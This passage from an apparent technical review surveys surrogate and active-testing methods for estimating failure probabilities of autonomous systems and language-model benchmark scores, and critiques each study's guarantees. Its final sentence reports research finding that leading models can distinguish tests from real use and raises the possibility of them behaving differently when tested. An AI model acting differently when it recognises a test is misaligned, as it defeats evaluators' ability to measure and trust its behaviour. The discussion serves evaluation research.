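| 5 s | 0.04 | 217% too high | over 60 |

Direct sampling would need about 72,000 accurate runs to meet this criterion. The surrogate alone reduces that number almost 900-fold, and adding a useful rough simulator halves it again. A simulator with a 25% error helped about as much as one with an 8% error, because the second GP can learn a difference that varies smoothly. The 5-second version produced false accidents across a whole region, and the experiment began with 200 of its misleading runs.

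The reference value is exact only for the recorded events. As an estimate for the traffic that the recordings represent, it has a standard error of about 4%, because about 618 of the events count as accidents.

### A runway detector that passes or fails

The smallest gap is a continuous margin, but some systems only pass or fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tests a neural network that locates the runway in camera images during landing. The conditions were the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The angle was normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the distance ranged up to 4 nautical miles, with shorter distances more likely. A flight simulator generated the image for each run, and the run failed if the network did not detect the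 runway.

The surrogate converts each fail into a positive number and each pass into a negative one, and fits a GP to these numbers with the Matérn kernel for $\nu = 1/2$. A logistic curve then turns the prediction into a failure probability $\hat f(x)$ between 0 and 1. Every round consists of three tests, each with its own acquisition function:

- *Exploration* picks a condition that is both likely and uncertain. It maximises $s(x)$ times a power of $p(x)$ that fades over the rounds, so the search eventually covers unlikely conditions too.
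- *Boundary refinement* looks for conditions where $\hat f(x)$ is close to 0.5, by maximising $\hat f(x)(1 - \hat f(x)) + 0.1\,s(x)$ times the same fading power of $p(x)$.
- *Failure sampling* draws a condition at random from $p$, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure or comes close to it.

The kernel parameters are fixed, so exploration takes no account of earlier results and simply spreads tests over the likely conditions.

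On an artificial problem with two square failure regions, 90 tests chosen using all three functions (exploration, boundary refinement and failure sampling) gave an average error of 3.6% in the failure probability. Exploration alone gave 4.4% but found far fewer failures. Failure sampling alone gave 22%, and boundary refinement alone gave 94%. Boundary refinement alone can use all its tests on the first region it finds. With 999 tests on each of three artificial problems, using all three functions gave errors of 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. Fitting the same surrogate to uniformly random tests gave 26%, 17% and 5%.

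For the runway detector, 571 of the 999 runs failed, whereas direct sampling would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058 and changed little after about 400 runs. This estimate has no reference value for comparison and no uncertainty interval. It was computed with the mean-only shortcut on a grid of 250,000 conditions, so it depends entirely on the surrogate classifying those conditions correctly. Renganathan and Booth's later method was designed to reduce this dependence.

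A direct check with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 17,000 runs. Even 1,000 random runs would have been informative, since six failures among them would put the failure probability between 0.2% and 1.3% with 95% confidence.

Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate also depends heavily on the assumed deployment distribution. If the detector failed exactly when the approach angle was more than 1.5 degrees from the mean, 0.27% of approaches would fail with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and 1.24% would fail with a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees. At the time of publication, an aircraft company was using the method to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo plane.

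### Encounters without a defined distance

Sometimes a margin exists only if the vehicle acts. Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford (2022), in *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions*, consider an automated car waiting at a T-junction. Another car approaches from a distance $D$ at constant speed $v$. If the waiting car pulls out at once with acceleration $a$, the distance between them after time $t$ is $D - vt + at^2/2$. This is smallest at $t = v/a$, when the speeds are equal, and the smallest distance is

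$$D - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

or zero if this is negative. If the sensors detect the other car and the predicted distance is too small, the automated car waits, and the metric has no value. If the other car is beyond sensor range, the automated car pulls out anyway and may fail.

The surrogate combines a GP classifier, which estimates the probability that the distance is defined, with a GP regression, which predicts the distance if it is. Multiplying the classifier's probability by the regression's failure probability gives the probability of failure at $x$. The rest of the procedure follows AK-MCS.

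Over five repetitions, the method stopped after an average of 81 tests and gave a mean estimate of 0.038, compared with an exact value of 0.0382 calculated from the formula. Direct sampling needs about 2,500 runs for a 10% relative standard error at this probability. The result shows that the two-part model works, but the test case has only two inputs and a simple formula, so it doesn't show how well the model would perform with a full driving simulator.

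The paper also reports an experiment that replaced undefined values with a constant that counts as safe. This created artificial jumps, which made the fitted length scale very short, and the method did not stop within 150 rounds. On a simpler test function, the method with the same replacement stopped after about 20 tests and estimated a failure probability of 0.019, about half the true value of 0.037. A classifier trained only on failure/no-failure labels gave accurate estimates but never met the stopping rule.

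Sadeghi and colleagues count undefined encounters as non-failures, so a car that never pulls out has a failure probability of zero. A developer should therefore also report the share of undefined encounters.

### When identical runs give different results

*Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber-Physical PWR Experiments* (McKenzie, Tarman and Lamb, 2020) uses a nondeterministic simulator, unlike the studies described so far. The simulator represents a hypothetical pressurised water reactor during a cyber attack. The attacker sends false commands to the heaters and sprayers that regulate the pressure, and the metric is whether the pressure crosses a critical threshold during the disruption. The uncertain inputs are the devices targeted and the values sent. Virtual machines run the control network's software, and a numerical model simulates the reactor. The experiments run in real time, so repeating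 them is slow.

The researchers first considered standard GPs and polynomial chaos, but found that the same inputs did not always produce the same output. This violates the assumption behind surrogates for deterministic simulators, such as a noise-free GP. In a demonstration with ten noisy measurements of a known curve, a noise-free GP followed the noise, and its interval was much too narrow near the data.

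McKenzie and colleagues therefore added a noise term. They also averaged predictions over many plausible kernel parameters instead of using only the most likely ones, so the intervals include uncertainty about those parameters. They fitted this model to the binary outcome and averaged its predictions over the assumed attacks to obtain an overall probability of crossing the threshold.

When outcomes are random, Moss and colleagues switch to importance sampling with the real results. They tested this on a simulated agent that navigates using noisy observations. For the rarer of two failure modes, the method produced failures in about 9% of runs, compared with 0.041% for direct sampling. The 0.041% reference value is based on about 41 failures in 100,000 direct runs, so it has a relative standard error of 16%.

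### A surrogate for one time step

*GAS* fits a polynomial that predicts a vehicle's next state from its current one and applies it repeatedly, whereas the surrogates above predict an outcome from the conditions at the start of a run. The main example is a robot that drives between two rows of crops. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the robot's heading and its distance from the centre line. The robot is safe while its heading is within 30 degrees of the row and its distance from the centre line is at most 0.228 m.

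The analyst chooses 121 combinations of heading and distance and generates 350 images for each, randomly varying the crop type, growth stage and lighting. Polynomials then describe how the mean and covariance of the network's estimates vary with the robot's true state. Another polynomial, of degree four, approximates a full 0.1-second step of perception, control and movement. The analyst uses it to simulate 10,000 robots for 100 steps.

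The reference simulation of 1,000 robots took 19.5 hours, and the surrogate took 8.5 hours in total. The surrogate was 2.3 times faster because generating and processing images takes nearly all the time, and it needs 42,350 images where the reference needs 100,000. The average speed-up over five scenarios with robots, carts and aircraft was 3.7 times. The saving is much larger when a developer changes only the controller, because the perception model accounts for over 99% of the computing time and remains valid.

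In every scenario, the difference between the surrogate's safety probability and the reference was statistically insignificant at 97 or more of the 100 time steps. This is weak evidence of agreement when failures are rare, because 1,000 runs can hardly distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from 0.004. Small errors can also accumulate over repeated steps. In one scenario, the simulated carts ended up an average of 0.16 m from the centre with the surrogate and 0.08 m with the original simulator.

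The surrogate draws each step's perception error independently. In a real field, the light and the crops change little over ten seconds, so successive errors would tend to push the robot in the same direction. The surrogate could therefore underestimate how often the robot leaves the safe region.

### Approving or rejecting a controller

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use a surrogate to help decide whether a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation) should run an industrial process. They test the method on a paper machine, using a proprietary simulator, and on a chemical plant, using the public Tennessee Eastman process benchmark. For the paper machine, the conditions $x$ are sensor noise, delay and drift. The metric starts at 1 and falls with the rate of constraint violations, the time the plant takes to recover, and a measure of the worst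 outcomes. A run fails if the metric is below 0.8.

The operator first fixes a deployment contract. It specifies the deployment distribution (here 70% normal and 30% stressed conditions), the highest acceptable failure probability (5%), the permitted rate of wrong approvals (10%), and a conventional controller that takes over if the method does not approve the new one. The procedure then has four steps:

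1. Fit a GP with a Matérn kernel ($\nu = 5/2$) to simulated runs, choosing conditions where the prediction is close to 0.8, the uncertainty is large and the contract makes the conditions likely.
2. Feed a summary of these runs into a neural network, which outputs a predicted risk $\hat r$ between 0 and 1.
3. Do the same for 500 other controllers, and run each in fresh random scenarios from the contract. A controller that fails in more than 5% of them is unsafe and gets the score $1 - \hat r$. A safe one gets 0. The 451st smallest of the 500 scores is the margin $g$.
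4. Approve the new controller if $\hat r + g \le 0.05$, reject it if $\hat r > 0.05$, and otherwise abstain.

The third step is a form of conformal calibration, which uses a predictor's past errors to bound its future ones without assuming that the predictor is accurate. If the method approves an unsafe controller, then $\hat r \le 0.05 - g$, so that controller's score $1 - \hat r$ is at least $0.95 + g$, which exceeds $g$. If the new controller and the 500 others are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score exceeds the 451st smallest of the others with probability at most 50/501. The probability that the new controller is both unsafe and approved is therefore below 10%.

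This argument does not depend on the GP's variance or the smoothness of the metric. A poor surrogate predicts risk poorly, so the method may approve few controllers or none, but the limit still holds.

The limit is an average over controllers from the same source, so it does not certify any particular one. The calibration controllers came from 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds each. A developer who trains a hundred controllers and submits the most promising, or who switches to a new training algorithm, breaks the exchangeability assumption. The 10% is a share of all controllers tested, including those rejected. If half are approved, the guarantee allows up to one in five approved controllers to be unsafe.

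The method also cannot approve a new controller, however good, if the margin $g$ exceeds 0.05. This happens as soon as 50 of the 500 calibration controllers are unsafe with a predicted risk below 0.95.

In the experiments, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline in the main comparison. The 4.4% is an observed average over both plants, and the rate on the public benchmark alone was 5.1%. The method reached a decision on 88.6% of controllers and abstained on the rest. Its search took 152 simulated runs per controller, compared with 280 to 320 for two of the baselines. A closer competitor, which searches for the failure boundary without weighting by the contract, needed 185 runs. When every method was set to decide 85% of cases, 4.8% of the new method's approvals were unsafe, compared with 7.2% of that competitor's.

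The 152 runs do not include calibration. Jang and colleagues consider 500 or more scenarios per controller enough for reliable labels, or at least 250,000 runs for 500 controllers. An operator can reuse this calibration set only while the plant, the contract and the training method for controllers stay the same.

The operator could instead use a much simpler test, which is to run the new controller in 152 random scenarios from the contract and approve it if it fails in at most two. A controller that fails in more than 5% of scenarios would pass less than 2% of the time. This limit holds for each controller, and the test requires no surrogate or calibration set. A controller that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass about 80% of the time. The paper's 14 baselines do not include this test, so the results do not establish that the surrogate improves on it. The surrogate is more useful when the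 acceptable failure probability is much lower. At 0.1%, the simple test needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

### From the simulator to the machine

These studies show that a surrogate can match the results of a large sample from the same simulator with a fraction of the computation. None of the studies measured the metric on a physical machine, and Jang and colleagues describe their guarantee as relative to the simulator. The paper machine's simulator reproduced the distributions, time patterns and step responses in held-out production records. These records cover only conditions that occurred in production, which may not include the long delays and strong drifts of the stress tests. Even within the simulator, a 30% mismatch between the contract and the actual conditions raised the share of unsafe approvals to 19.4%, and regular recalibration lowered it to 9.2%.

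Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, tried to include the difference between the simulator and the real machine in the estimate. Their system is a self-balancing Segway that has to reach a target from any starting position in a square area. The metric is 0.95 radians minus the largest tilt within 15 seconds, so a negative value means the Segway tilted too far. One GP models the simulator's metric as a function of the starting position. A second GP models the largest difference in tilt between a simulated run and a real run from the same position.

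The method searches for the lowest value of the simulator's expected metric and the highest value of the expected gap, using the kind of band that requires a bound on the RKHS norm. It found that the lowest metric was at least 0.46 and the highest gap at most 0.38. The real system's expected metric is therefore at least $0.46 - 0.38 = 0.08$ at every starting position, with a stated probability of at least 84%. The paper subtracts another 0.08 to allow for variation between runs, which leaves a lower bound of zero.

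The gap of 0.38 serves as $\Delta$, the limit on how much a metric can change between testing and use. Because the result holds at every starting position, the average is at least 0.08 under any deployment distribution over those positions. By the paper's count, the method needed 128 tests of the real system. Testing the system directly took 385 tests but gave a much better lower limit of 0.31, even after allowing for variation between runs.

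The stated probability depends on the norm bounds, which Akella and colleagues set to 0.2 for the simulator's metric and 0.1 for the gap. With a prior mean of zero, a function's values cannot exceed its norm times the kernel scale $\sigma_0$, so a metric that is at least 0.46 everywhere can have a norm of 0.2 only if $\sigma_0$ is at least 2.3. The "real" Segway was the same simulator with random disturbances to its starting position, heading and tilt. A physical Segway can differ in other ways, such as worn tyres or a delayed motor response, and the gap may then change abruptly between the tested positions.

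For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues suggest repeating some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly in a real aircraft and comparing the detector's outputs. A few flights could reveal that the simulator is badly wrong, but confirming a small failure probability takes many more. The estimated failure probability is 0.58%. To show with 95% confidence that simulation and flight disagree in a smaller share of approaches than that, a developer would need about 515 randomly chosen approaches with no disagreements. Approaches that are too dangerous to fly would remain unchecked.

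## Studies that estimate the scores of generative AI models

For a language model, a condition $x$ is a prompt, and a test consists of generating an answer and grading it. The distribution $p$ is usually uniform over a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the model fails on prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, the expected metric is the share of prompts it fails on. A developer could find this share exactly by testing the model on every prompt, but answers take time to generate and often need human graders. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites a cost of 9,337 dollars for one run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Developers repeat such runs for every new version of a model.

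Other models have usually answered the same prompts already, and their scores show which prompts the same models tend to fail. The analyst can use these scores to build a kernel, even though prompts have no natural distance between them.

### Learning the prior from other models

In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind turn these earlier scores into a Gaussian process prior. The method has four steps:

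1. Collect the scores $y_{ij}$ of $N$ source models on all $M$ prompts.
2. Use each prompt's average score $\bar y_j$ as the prior mean, and the covariance of the scores across models as the kernel:
$$k(x_j, x_l) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_{ij} - \bar y_j)(y_{il} - \bar y_l).$$
3. Run the new model on the prompt that most reduces the variance $V$ of the average, update the posterior, and repeat.
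4. Report the average of the posterior mean over all prompts.

The last two steps are Bayesian quadrature with a finite list of conditions. Testing prompt $x$ reduces $V$ by

$$\frac{\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j} c(x_j, x)\Big)^2}{s(x)^2 + \nu^2},$$

so the method picks the prompt whose result correlates most strongly with the average over the whole benchmark. As usual with fixed kernel parameters, the analyst can choose a whole batch of prompts in advance.

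If no other model has answered the prompts, *ProEval* computes a Matérn kernel from text embeddings instead. It uses the embeddings as they are or first adjusts them with a small neural network trained on scores from other benchmarks. This version requires the metric to vary smoothly over the embeddings. The version based on scores doesn't, but it requires the new model to fail in the same patterns as the source models.

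If every source model gets the same score on a prompt, the kernel is zero there. The surrogate's prediction for the new model on that prompt then has no uncertainty, and a test result that contradicts it doesn't change any prediction, even for the same prompt. Suppose all source models pass 900 of 1,000 prompts, and the new model fails on 50 of those 900. Under the paper's formulas, the estimated failure rate leaves out these 50 failures and stays 0.05 too low, even if the analyst tests all 1,000 prompts and the surrogate is exactly right about the other 100.

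### ProEval's results

Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on nine datasets of 700 to 2,000 prompts. Four of the datasets concern safety. In these, the models judge whether a text or an image is safe, and a verdict that differs from the human label counts as a failure. The score therefore measures how well a model recognises harm, not how often its own answers are harmful.

The table gives the error in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash when the method is limited to testing 1% of the prompts, or 15 per safety dataset.

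| Dataset | Random sampling | Prior from scores | Prior from adjusted embeddings | Prior from raw embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (safety) | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.125 |
| DICES (safety) | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.253 | 0.178 |
| Jigsaw (safety) | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| DIVE (safety, images) | 0.108 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.117 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
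| MMLU (law questions) | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.080 |

With a prior from scores, the method beats random sampling on every dataset, but it is less clear how much of this comes from the tests. The same prior with randomly chosen tests had an error of 0.001 on ToxicChat and 0.064 on DICES, so choosing tests carefully didn't help on either dataset. It helped on the law questions, where random choice gave an error of 0.048. For several datasets, the estimate came within 0.01 of the true rate after one or two tests. Pass or fail results on two prompts contain very little information, so most of that accuracy must come from the source models. The results table doesn't include the source models' average with no tests, which would be the natural comparison.

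Some of the small errors are probably luck. Each *ProEval* figure comes from a single deterministic run, while the figures for random sampling are averages of five runs. With raw embeddings, the error on ToxicChat was 0.125 when the method could use other models' scores for its prior mean. When it had no such scores and assumed a failure rate of 0.5 everywhere, the error was 0.003, about 40 times smaller, even though having less information should not improve the estimate that much.

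The paper's main claim is that *ProEval* needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to come within 0.01 of the true rate. The count stops when the error first drops that low, but a developer who does not know the true rate cannot tell when that happens, and the error may rise again afterwards.

Results also depend on how closely the new model resembles the source models. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the error on DICES was 0.108 with the prior from scores and 0.057 with random sampling. For GPT-5.2 on DIVE, the error was 0.145, compared with 0.092 for random sampling. For Claude 3.5 Haiku on DICES, the error was 0.117 to three decimals, both with the method's own choice of tests and with all five random selections. The test results evidently did not affect that estimate, as would happen if the prior variance were close to zero.

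To prevent such failures, *ProEval* groups models by their scores on other benchmarks. It uses only source models from the new model's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three. When Huang and colleagues built priors for GSM8K from every possible pair of source models, the worst pairs gave up to 100 times the error of the best.

### What the theorem bounds

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is "unbiased and bounded". Both words refer to a different target from the one a reader might expect. Assume that all models' score functions are draws from one Gaussian process, and let $S_t$ be the estimate that an analyst who knew this process would compute after $t$ tests. Let $\hat S_t$ be the estimate from the learned prior. The theorem states that $\hat S_t$ equals $S_t$ on average and that, with probability $1 - \delta$,

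$$|\hat S_t - S_t| \le \sqrt{\frac{4M\big(t + 1 + 2\sqrt{tL} + 2L - 2/N\big)}{(N - t - 2)\,\delta}}\;\sqrt{\kappa + \nu^2}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{4M}{\delta},$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the prior variance. The true failure rate does not appear. Even an analyst with the true prior would have some error after 15 tests, and this error comes on top of the bound.

The theorem assumes far more source models than tests. In the experiments, at most 15 models could serve as sources, so with 15 tests $N - t - 2$ is negative and the theorem does not apply. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if it is below 1. With 1,500 prompts, 15 tests, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\kappa + \nu^2 = 0.25$ (the variance of a coin toss), that requires about two million source models.

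Huang and colleagues note that the bound is informative only if the number of source models grows faster than the number of prompts. They suggest that developers can get enough source models by counting the intermediate versions saved during training. However, the bound is still 14 with 10,000 such versions, and versions from the same training run are hardly independent draws. The bound includes the factor $M$ because the proof limits the error at every prompt simultaneously. Only the average error matters, so a better proof might give a much smaller bound. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and rely on the experiments instead.

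### Deciding when to stop

In *ProEval*, the analyst chooses the number of tests. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), also developed at Google DeepMind, uses the surrogate to set this number. It puts two prompts in the same group if each source model has the same score on both, and the surrogate represents the new model's ability on each group. For pass/fail scores, the prior covariance between two groups is $\alpha e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the share of source models whose scores differ between the groups. The method fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results.

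If group $b$ contains $M_b$ prompts, of which the analyst has tested $n_b$, and $m_b$ is the posterior mean of the ability, the estimated average score is

$$\frac1M\Big(\sum_{\text{tested}} y_i + \sum_b (M_b - n_b)\,m_b\Big).$$

The estimate uses real scores for tested prompts and predicted scores for the rest. Once every prompt has been tested, the estimate therefore equals the true average and its variance is zero. In the example with 900 prompts that all source models pass, these prompts form one group with a positive prior variance, so failures among them do change the estimate.

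The group can be too coarse, though. If the source models cannot tell 900 prompts apart, the new model may still find some of them much harder than others, and an error in one $m_b$ then affects most of the estimate. When too many prompts share a score pattern, *BayesAME* therefore chooses tests at random and switches to a corrected sample average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{tested}} y_i + \sum_b\Big(\frac{M_b}{M} - \frac{n_b}{n}\Big)m_b.$$

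Suppose 80% of a benchmark's prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and the model scores 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.4 on hard ones. A random sample that happens to contain 30% hard prompts has an average of 0.75. The correction adds $0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.05$, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 0.80.

Testing stops when the estimate has barely changed over the last 30 tests and the 95% credible interval is narrow enough. The experiments used strict widths, from 0.005 to 0.03. On a benchmark of 1,890 prompts where a model fails half the time, random sampling would need about 1,310 tests to reach even an interval 0.03 wide.

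This rule controls only the width of the surrogate's interval, which can be far too narrow if the kernel is poor. The width also depends on a noise variance that Cordero Encinar and colleagues set by hand, to 0.0001 when nearly all prompts have distinct score patterns and to 0.1 otherwise. They find that the typical error at the stopping point compares well with that of other methods, but they do not report how often the interval contains the true score, in either the main text or the appendix.

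In their comparison with *ProEval*, Cordero Encinar and colleagues add up the root mean squared error over every possible number of tests, giving later errors more weight. They run one set of experiments with randomly selected new models and another with the ten best models as the new ones. In the second set, all source models are clearly weaker than the new models, as often happens when a developer releases a better model.

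| Benchmark and new models | Random sampling | *BayesAME* | *ProEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions), random selection | 76 | 62 | 96 |
| GPQA, ten best | 82 | 69 | 418 |
| IFEval (following instructions), random selection | 72 | 50 | 79 |
| IFEval, ten best | 65 | 58 | 1,017 |
| MMLU-Pro (business and law), random selection | 28 | 13 | 83 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten best | 41 | 27 | 571 |

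On the paper's measure, where lower is better, *ProEval* beat the plain average of random tests in only one of 24 comparisons. Cordero Encinar and colleagues explain that *ProEval*'s estimate averages the fitted abilities, not the scores, and can therefore stay far from the truth even after a large share of the benchmark has been tested. They ran *ProEval* without its rule for withholding an estimate when there are too few similar models, and their measure emphasises large numbers of tests, where *ProEval* is weakest. The two papers are compatible. For example, if the failure rate is 10%, an estimate that stays 0.02 off is much better than the average of 15 random tests but worse than the average of 1,000.

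For MMLU-Pro, each score in the table is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. *BayesAME* made its largest gains with these continuous scores, which, like a measured margin, give more information than a pass/fail result. Nearly every prompt also has its own pattern of scores, so the method can choose its tests. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried adding prompt embeddings but found no tangible improvement. Together with the mixed results for embeddings in *ProEval*, this gives little support for the assumption that scores vary smoothly with the meaning of a prompt.

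Both groups also tried replacing the ordinary Gaussian process with surrogates designed for scores between 0 and 1, but found that the approximations these surrogates require made the estimates worse.

### Keeping the guarantees of random sampling

*ProEval* takes its answer from the surrogate, as does *BayesAME* when it chooses its own tests. The alternative is to let the surrogate decide only where to test. Wu and colleagues do this with a method called Factorized Active Querying. It describes every question and every language model by a short list of numbers, $v_j$ and $u$, and predicts the probability of a correct answer as

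$$\hat p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u^\top v_j}}.$$

The analyst learns the $v_j$ from earlier models' results and updates $u$ after every answer from the new model. In each round, the method draws a question $I$ at random with probability $q(I)$, records the result $z_I$ (1 for a correct answer), and computes

$$\phi = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat p_j + \frac{1}{M}\,\frac{z_I - \hat p_I}{q(I)}.$$

The estimated accuracy is the average of $\phi$ over all rounds. Like the residual correction described earlier, it is unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are, as long as the predictions and drawing probabilities for each test are set before the test is run.

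If the predictions were exactly right, the variance would be smallest with $q(j)$ proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p_j(1 - \hat p_j)}$. The method would then draw a question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly about five times as often as one that it has a 99% chance of answering correctly. In early rounds, when $u$ is still uncertain, the method instead favours questions whose answers give more information about the new model. It spreads a small share of the probability, typically 5%, evenly over all questions so that it can still draw those whose outcomes it predicts with certainty.

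Wu and colleagues tested this method on records of 4,400 models and 21,600 questions. They used the records of the 2,200 older models to estimate the accuracy of each of the 2,200 newer ones, 100 times per model. When the older models' records were complete, the intervals were as narrow as those from random sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 1,500 questions gave intervals as narrow as about 7,500 randomly sampled ones would. The gain was 1.8 to 2.4 times when compared with the strongest competing method, which was chosen after the results were in to give the competition an advantage.

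This is also the most thorough check of coverage described so far. About 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy, with a shortfall of less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets. Coverage did not vary with a model's release date or accuracy. The theory guarantees this coverage only as the number of tests grows. An interval with guaranteed coverage at 1,200 tests, based on a standard inequality, would extend 1.57 either side of the estimate, which is useless because accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

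When the records are poor, the method becomes less efficient but stays valid. With only 0.1% of the older scores available, the advantage was small, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. On a benchmark with no records, using text embeddings to transfer information from another benchmark helped at most as much as asking 1.32 times as many questions. Tuning the method also requires extra tests on other models, which is worthwhile only for a developer who evaluates many versions.

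*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to cases where the main expense is obtaining correct labels. The surrogate is a second language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and predicts the label of every other input. The method is more likely to select inputs where the surrogate predicts a large loss for the tested model, and it reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. The surrogate is not updated after this first step, so it needs only one pass over the data. It can also be much smaller than the tested model. For example, the paper uses a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to test the 70-billion-parameter version.

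Berrada and colleagues also considered an estimator that takes its answer directly from the surrogate. They preferred the reweighted estimator because a crude surrogate then affects only which examples are tested, not the estimate. Active testing reduced the error by 32% in the median case compared with random testing. Since the paper measures squared error, random testing would need about one and a half times as many labels to match this. Active testing did poorly on one dataset because many labels were wrong, and a method that favours surprising results will select mislabelled examples.

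Berrada and colleagues judge accuracy from a single run by resampling the reweighted losses. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. The procedure treats the losses as independent, although each choice of input depends on earlier ones, and it has no proof of convergence.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a safe answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the answer to prompt $j$ fails. A benchmark with one answer per prompt then has a variance from run to run of

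$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j(1 - q_j).$$

If each of 1,500 prompts fails with probability 0.1, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.008, and two complete runs typically differ by about 0.011. An estimation error of 0.002 is smaller than that difference. If 150 prompts always fail and the rest never do, the failure rate is still 0.1 but does not vary between runs.

Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero does not remove it entirely. Wu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Blackwell and co-workers, who found variation between runs even at zero temperature with a fixed random seed.

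*BayesAME* and Factorized Active Querying both estimate the average of one fixed set of recorded scores. Their intervals therefore cover the uncertainty from untested prompts but not from the model's randomness. A developer who wants the expected failure rate has to add the variance from that randomness.

With a fixed number of tests, new prompts are at least as good as repeated ones for estimating the average. If the analyst draws $n$ prompts from a large population and runs each $r$ times, the variance of the estimated rate is

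$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q(X))}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[q(X)(1 - q(X))\big]}{nr}.$$

For a fixed product $nr$, this is smallest at $r = 1$. But one run per prompt cannot identify prompts that fail occasionally. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time and 100 people send it, there is a 63% chance that at least one receives a harmful answer. A tester would need to run that prompt 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing one.

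### Rare harms

All these methods estimate the result of a complete benchmark run at lower cost, but even a complete run is often too imprecise to measure rare harms. If a model gives harmless answers to all 1,500 prompts drawn from ordinary conversations, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.2%. A service that gives ten million answers a day could therefore still give almost 20,000 harmful ones.

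Most benchmarks are not drawn from ordinary conversations. Wu and colleagues point out that curated collections often include adversarial and unusual cases and may not represent what users ask. A model's failure rate on such a collection can be far higher than in deployment, or far lower if the collection omits the prompts that cause failures.

*ProEval* includes a search for prompts a model is likely to fail on, which is a different task from estimating the model's score. On StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, 48% of the prompts it picked led to failures, compared with 17% of random ones. A developer can use these failures to improve the model, but 48% is not an estimate of the failure rate on the benchmark. The results can't be reweighted to estimate that rate either, because the probability of picking each prompt is unknown.

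In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) study how to estimate the probability that a model's output has some property when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. They call this problem low probability estimation, and they assume that the model and the exact distribution of its inputs are given. In their experiments, they estimated how often small language models would choose a particular rare token (a word or part of a word).

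One study compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to values not yet seen. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a tester who sees only its answers cannot use them.

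Extrapolation resembles the earlier remedy of modelling a continuous margin instead of a pass/fail result, because the internal values show how close a model came to the rare output. It is also sensitive to the analyst's assumptions about the tail. Suppose the margin against a harmful output is normally distributed with a mean of 8. The probability that the margin falls below zero is about 0.00000005 if the standard deviation is 1.5, and about 90 times higher if it is 1.8. A few hundred ordinary prompts are enough to distinguish the two standard deviations, but not to confirm that the distribution is still normal more than four standard deviations from its mean.

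Even an accurate estimate may not hold in real use if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because this would change $f$ itself. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models of the time could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance.
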